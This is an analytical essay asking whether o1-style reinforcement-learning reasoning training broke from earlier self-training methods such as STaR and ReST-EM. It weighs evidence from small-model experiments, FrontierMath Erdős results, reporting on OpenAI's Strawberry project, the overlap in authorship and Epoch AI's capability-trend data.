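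Much of this improvement probably came from better formatting. Before training, the model answered one test question by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to fixing such habits, whether the model was trained on one problem or the full set, though training on the wind problem also produced some further improvement. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer questions properly, gained far less. Its score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the wind problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems.

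A model can't learn much mathematics from a single problem, so nearly all of Qwen's improvement must have come from abilities it already had. This is a good reason to distrust claims that rest only on a Qwen model's gains on MATH. Qwen's result doesn't show that R1-Zero gained no new abilities from its much longer run on far more problems. GPT-2 is the opposite case from Qwen. STaR failed on it because it wrote so few sound solutions that training had almost nothing to make more likely.

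### What each answer would imply

If o1-style training only makes existing abilities more reliable, it has much in common with filtered fine-tuning. ReST-EM also reweights what the model already writes, and its pass@k gains over the base model were usually largest at k = 1. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO left pass@64 slightly below the starting model's. On this view, the two methods differ in how efficiently they reach the same kind of result.

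*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that if training only sharpens the base model's distribution, its gains should level off at a limit set by the base model, and better sampling could replace the training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Karan and Du got improvements comparable to those from reinforcement learning, with no training and no reward, by sampling whole solutions from a base model in proportion to their probability raised to a power. With a power of 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This works only where the base model already prefers good solutions to bad ones.

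If reasoning training discovers new abilities, we need to explain why the earlier loops did not seem to. They may have stopped too soon. ReST-EM ran for two or three rounds, while the combined steps in the grammar took thousands of iterations to spread. Their solutions may also have been too short to contain many steps to combine. The learning rule could be another reason, since filtering stalled in the grammar even with samples from the current model. The older loops may still have made some discoveries. Polu and colleagues' expert iteration proved six inequalities at a depth where search with the untrained model had proved none.

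### Open problems in mathematics

Solving a problem that no mathematician had solved seems like the strongest evidence of a new ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other leading models solved none.

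Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups, which brought the number of problems Astra had solved to five. Astra solved one of these in all six attempts at it, another in all four, and the other three in only some attempts. All 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems failed. By late October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by people as well as by AI. None of the models it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, and all the solutions came after that.

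Astra therefore can't have memorised these proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats earlier results of this kind, such as one on Erdős's unit distance problem, as an "existence proof" that AI can make major contributions to research mathematics. Such results count against the idea that training only helps a model retrieve solutions from its pre-training data.

But sharpening, as Yue and colleagues describe it, concerns what the base model can produce, whether or not it was in the training data. A proof can be new to mathematics and still be one that the base model would produce once in ten thousand attempts. Checking this would require many samples from Astra's base model, which OpenAI has not released. Epoch AI notes that companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results in mathematics. Without knowing how Astra was trained, nobody outside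 OpenAI can tell how much of a proof is due to pre-training, reinforcement learning, or the tools and time the model was given.

The test would be expensive even with full access. One of Astra's two solutions in the official run cost $218, and at that price 1,024 attempts at a single problem would cost about $223,000. A base model would also need a lot of help to work on one problem for 15 hours, as Astra did, and it would be hard to tell how much of the result came from that help.

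## The arguments for continuity and for a break

Settling the question of new abilities would not settle whether o1 was a new paradigm, because people on both sides also cite the origins of its method, what surprised its makers, and how fast AI has improved since. Several of them hold parts of both positions.

### The case for continuity

The simplest argument for continuity comes from the Alignment Forum post that set out four possible procedures for o1. The post argues that o1 fits the existing way of building language models, because OpenAI took a pre-trained model and changed its later training.

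Xiang and colleagues think that o1 reasons in a way earlier models did not, but they also show how a small change to STaR could teach such reasoning. They call the result Meta-STaR:

1. A model works on a problem with the help of a search procedure, and a program records every attempt.
2. The program checks the final solution.
3. If the solution passes, the whole record goes into the training set, including the abandoned attempts.
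4. Training minimises −log p(record, solution | question).

For the earlier problem of four $8 tickets with a quarter off, STaR would keep an ordinary worked solution. Meta-STaR might keep one with a false start, such as "a quarter of 8 is 2, 32 − 2 = 30, but the discount applies to every ticket, so 32 − 8 = 24". Meta-STaR uses STaR's filter and form of objective and changes only the training text. On this view, long reasoning can be trained with the existing method, using a new kind of example.

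Their own experiment with a related method gives limited support for this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on sequences of up to seven earlier attempts followed by a correct solution. The model learned to try more often on harder problems, averaging 2.45 solutions at the easiest level and 5.84 at the hardest, but its best run improved on the original model by only 2%. They attribute this to the small training set and a poor match between the examples and a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

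### What the press reported about Strawberry

Some of the evidence for continuity predates o1's release, so it could not have been fitted to o1's results. In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that an unnamed source had compared an OpenAI project called Strawberry, formerly Q*, to STaR. The project involved a specialised form of post-training. Two months later, Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, identified o1 as the model OpenAI called Strawberry internally.

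The comparison between Strawberry and STaR is vague. The source spoke only of similarities, which could mean that both used the same filter or just that both trained a model on its own reasoning. The internal document that Reuters saw described what Strawberry was for but not how it worked. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that such methods could in theory take language models beyond human intelligence, but he was talking about STaR. He had no connection to OpenAI and did not know the project.

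The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry project reportedly cracks over 90% of tough math contest problems* repeats the comparison and adds a description of Quiet-STaR. It relies on the same Reuters source, so it does not independently confirm the comparison.

### Shared authors

OpenAI published a list of the people who worked on o1, and many of them had written earlier papers on training or checking reasoning.

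| Earlier paper | Authors on o1's list | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, trained verifiers | 7 of 12 | Bavarian, Chen, Cobbe, Hesse, Kaiser, Kosaraju, Tworek |
| Uesato and colleagues, outcome and process feedback | 2 of 9 | Song, Uesato |
| Lightman and colleagues, 800,000 step labels | 5 of 10 | Baker, Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman, Sutskever |

These matches are based on names alone, but the names are distinctive. Jerry Tworek led the o1 project overall. Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman, Song and Sutskever are among its 21 "foundational contributors", and Sutskever also co-wrote the GPT-f paper on theorem proving. Jonathan Uesato worked on o1's safety evaluations, so his role is weak evidence about its training.

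Neither Zelikman nor Goodman is on the list, so the overlap is with the work on verifiers and step labels, not with STaR, although researchers can use a published method without hiring its inventors. The overlap shows that o1's makers knew the earlier methods very well, but not that they used them.

### The case for a break

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, wrote that o1 "could drive two paradigm shifts in AI", one from supervised learning to reinforcement learning and the other from scaling only training computation to also scaling the computation used for answering. They did not claim that either shift needed a new algorithm. Their plan for reproducing o1 uses existing parts, and they give AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, as a prominent example of search and learning improving each other.

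Lambert took a similar view soon after the release, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. He called o1 "a paradigm-shifting AI model", mainly because it made spending more computation on each answer worthwhile. He also described the work as "still training a language model, and mostly fine-tuning one at that".

Members of the o1 team went further in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Akkaya called the models "fundamentally different from what we're used to with LLMs". Brown recalled long discussions about how to make a model backtrack or notice its mistakes. He said the team eventually decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and these abilities appeared almost by themselves.

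Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and the team had built several systems specifically for it. The method behind o1 outperformed them all. When he read the chains of thought, he saw the model get stuck, write that it was stuck, and step back, which he had not expected from a model that only predicts the next token. Cobbe and colleagues had similarly written in 2021 that such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", and seven of those researchers later worked on o1.

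This is the strongest evidence for a break, because the people who knew the earlier methods best did not foresee the result. It also affects how to interpret the shared authorship. Lightman did not describe the special systems, but his published work at the time was on checking solutions step by step. If those systems used similar ideas, o1 succeeded by replacing its makers' earlier work rather than extending it.

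However, the team's surprise depends on what they believed beforehand. Later tests found some backtracking in base models before any reinforcement learning, so the ability may have been less new than it seemed to them. They were also talking about a product they had just released, and they used "paradigm shift" loosely. Akkaya also applied the phrase to ChatGPT, which she described as a universal interface. Brown said that o1 came from years of research, much of which had not worked out.

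### What people expected in 2023 and 2024

R1's main ingredients, an answer key and a policy gradient, both have clear ancestors. But it is easy to pick out those ancestors once the result is known and to forget the other methods that looked just as promising. These are some of the published expectations, set against what DeepSeek reported:

| Who | Expected ingredient | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
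| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | Reinforcement learning as "a natural next step" after verifiers trained on steps | Reinforcement learning, with no rewards for steps |
| Lambert, 2024 | Several candidates for each step, which the model scores as it answers | One continuous chain of thought |
| Lambert, 2024 | Skilled annotators who write the first examples of long reasoning | No examples for R1-Zero |
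| Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | Search during both training and use, with denser rewards where possible | Tree search tried and dropped |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | Self-correction and similar habits in place before reinforcement learning | No such preparation for R1-Zero |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuning on written-out searches, followed by reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning without that first stage |

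All but the first of these people wrote after o1's release and had seen its results and sample chains of thought, yet they still expected more components than R1 turned out to need. Lambert thought OpenAI had almost certainly used extra models to rate reasoning during training. He also thought it would be extremely hard for a language model to correct itself without something to grade its steps. These guesses were reasonable, and some may be right about o1 even though they are wrong about R1.

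The table counts against the claim that o1-style training was the obvious next step, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the methods. STaR's update is close to a policy gradient whether or not anyone in 2023 expected it to matter.

A further problem with arguing from precedents is that every design in the table has one. If o1 had turned out to use tree search, people could have traced it to the Hex program of 2017, and if it had used rewards for each step, to Uesato and colleagues. The claim that o1 had a precedent was therefore almost certain to be true, which makes it fairly uninformative. The claim that one of the simplest precedents was enough is much more informative, because it could easily have been false. R1 is strong evidence that this was true of R1 itself, but the support for o1 is only indirect, such as Brown's description of the method as clean and scalable.

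### Faster progress from April 2024

A known method can still produce a sudden change in results. The main evidence that this happened is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A second series, from the organisation METR, tracks how long a task AI models can complete, and its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

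The April date is a problem for anyone who credits o1 with raising the best public score, because OpenAI released the first versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months later, in September 2024. In July, OpenAI's latest product was still GPT-4o, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) described human reasoning as "somewhere on the horizon". TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* dates the breakthrough behind Strawberry to 2023, but an unreleased model could not have raised the public score.

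The date may be imprecise. Suppose that the best score rose by 8 points a year until September, jumped 3 points when o1-preview came out, and then rose by 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one in April, 3/7 of a year before September. A fit made of two joined lines could therefore place the change months before the model that caused it. Alternatively, ordinary models may have started improving faster that spring, in which case o1 caused only part of the acceleration.

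Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to four measures of AI capabilities and compares how well each curve predicts held-out data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and two separate straight lines gave the best predictions for those three. This looks more like a single change of pace than progress that keeps accelerating, and Epoch AI thinks reasoning models were probably responsible.

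More recently, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. This is closer to a direct comparison, but it isn't a fair test, because once companies saw that reasoning models worked, they had good reason to put their best researchers and most of their new computation into them. Nobody knows how fast the other models would have improved with the same effort.

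The size of the change also depends on the scale. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. If the scale is stretched at the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. METR's measure doesn't have this problem, because its unit is the time a task takes a person. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses METR's revised tasks and finds that the length of tasks models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and is now growing tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth is now roughly twice as fast, a much bigger change than 40%, so both estimates show acceleration but differ on its size.

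Even if o1-style training caused all of the acceleration, that would not mean its learning rule was new. A rapid increase in the compute used to train with an old method, like the increase from o1 to o3, could produce the same trend.

### Three meanings of "paradigm"

If "paradigm" means a learning rule, there was no break. Uesato and colleagues called STaR "Final-answer RL" in 2022, and DeepSeek published GRPO before o1 came out. However, OpenAI could have used an unpublished rule that differs from both. Lightman said in the interview that OpenAI runs "algorithms that have never been invented before", but he was describing the company's engineering in general.

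The case for a break is stronger if "break" means a new way to turn computation into results. Brown compares o1 with AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move, and it was noticeably worse than the top human players if it had to move at once. Its tree search worked for Go but not, for example, for poker, whereas thinking for longer improved o1's answers in mathematics, programming and science. The idea of thinking for longer was old, but no earlier general language model had steadily improved by doing so.

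A paradigm can also be a research programme, meaning a group of people with shared aims and methods. OpenAI's changed gradually. In *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman recalls that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor decided to scale up reinforcement learning "as a baseline to see where it broke", when most researchers thought it would not scale. That led to OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, and both men later helped lead o1. Brown's baseline of letting the model think for longer followed the same approach.

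For the rest of the field, the change was more abrupt. Other companies had also been working on reasoning before o1, but o1's results showed them where to put their resources. DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar recipes within about four months.

Lambert called o1 paradigm-shifting, by which he meant a change in how people use computation. He could still regard it as a fine-tuned language model because that describes how it was trained.

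### What continuity implies for forecasts

If o1 was mostly a scaled-up version of known methods, competitors should have been able to copy it quickly, because they lacked only the right combination and the engineering. This prediction could have failed. Lambert expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than one of ChatGPT, and he thought it would need good models for scoring reasoning steps. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, having trained it without such models.

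Continuity also suggests that later systems will share the strengths and weaknesses of the earlier loops. They should improve most where a program can check the result and the model already succeeds some of the time. Brown's related explanation for why o1 was better at science and mathematics than at other subjects is that solutions there are often much easier to check than to find. A new source of reward, such as a reliable judge of arguments with no answer key, would be a reason to revise this forecast.

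Progress can be fast or uneven even when the learning rule is old. Someone who knew in September 2024 that the rule was old and extended the earlier trend in Epoch AI's index would have predicted a rise of about 16 points over two years. At the later rate, the rise is 28 points. Continuity of method also does little to help predict which known method will work next, as the failed expectations about tree search and step rewards show.

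The pace probably depends more on how long companies can keep increasing the computation for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much computation as its pre-training. One tenfold increase would raise that figure to 37.5%, and a second would raise it to 375%. After that, computation for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation.

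*Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds* (Wiggers, 2025) reported an earlier forecast of this kind, a May 2025 Epoch AI analysis suggesting that progress from reasoning models could slow within as little as a year. More than a year later, in September 2026, Epoch AI still described the rise since o1-preview as a straight line. Epoch AI had presented the slowdown only as a possibility, and larger total budgets may have postponed it.
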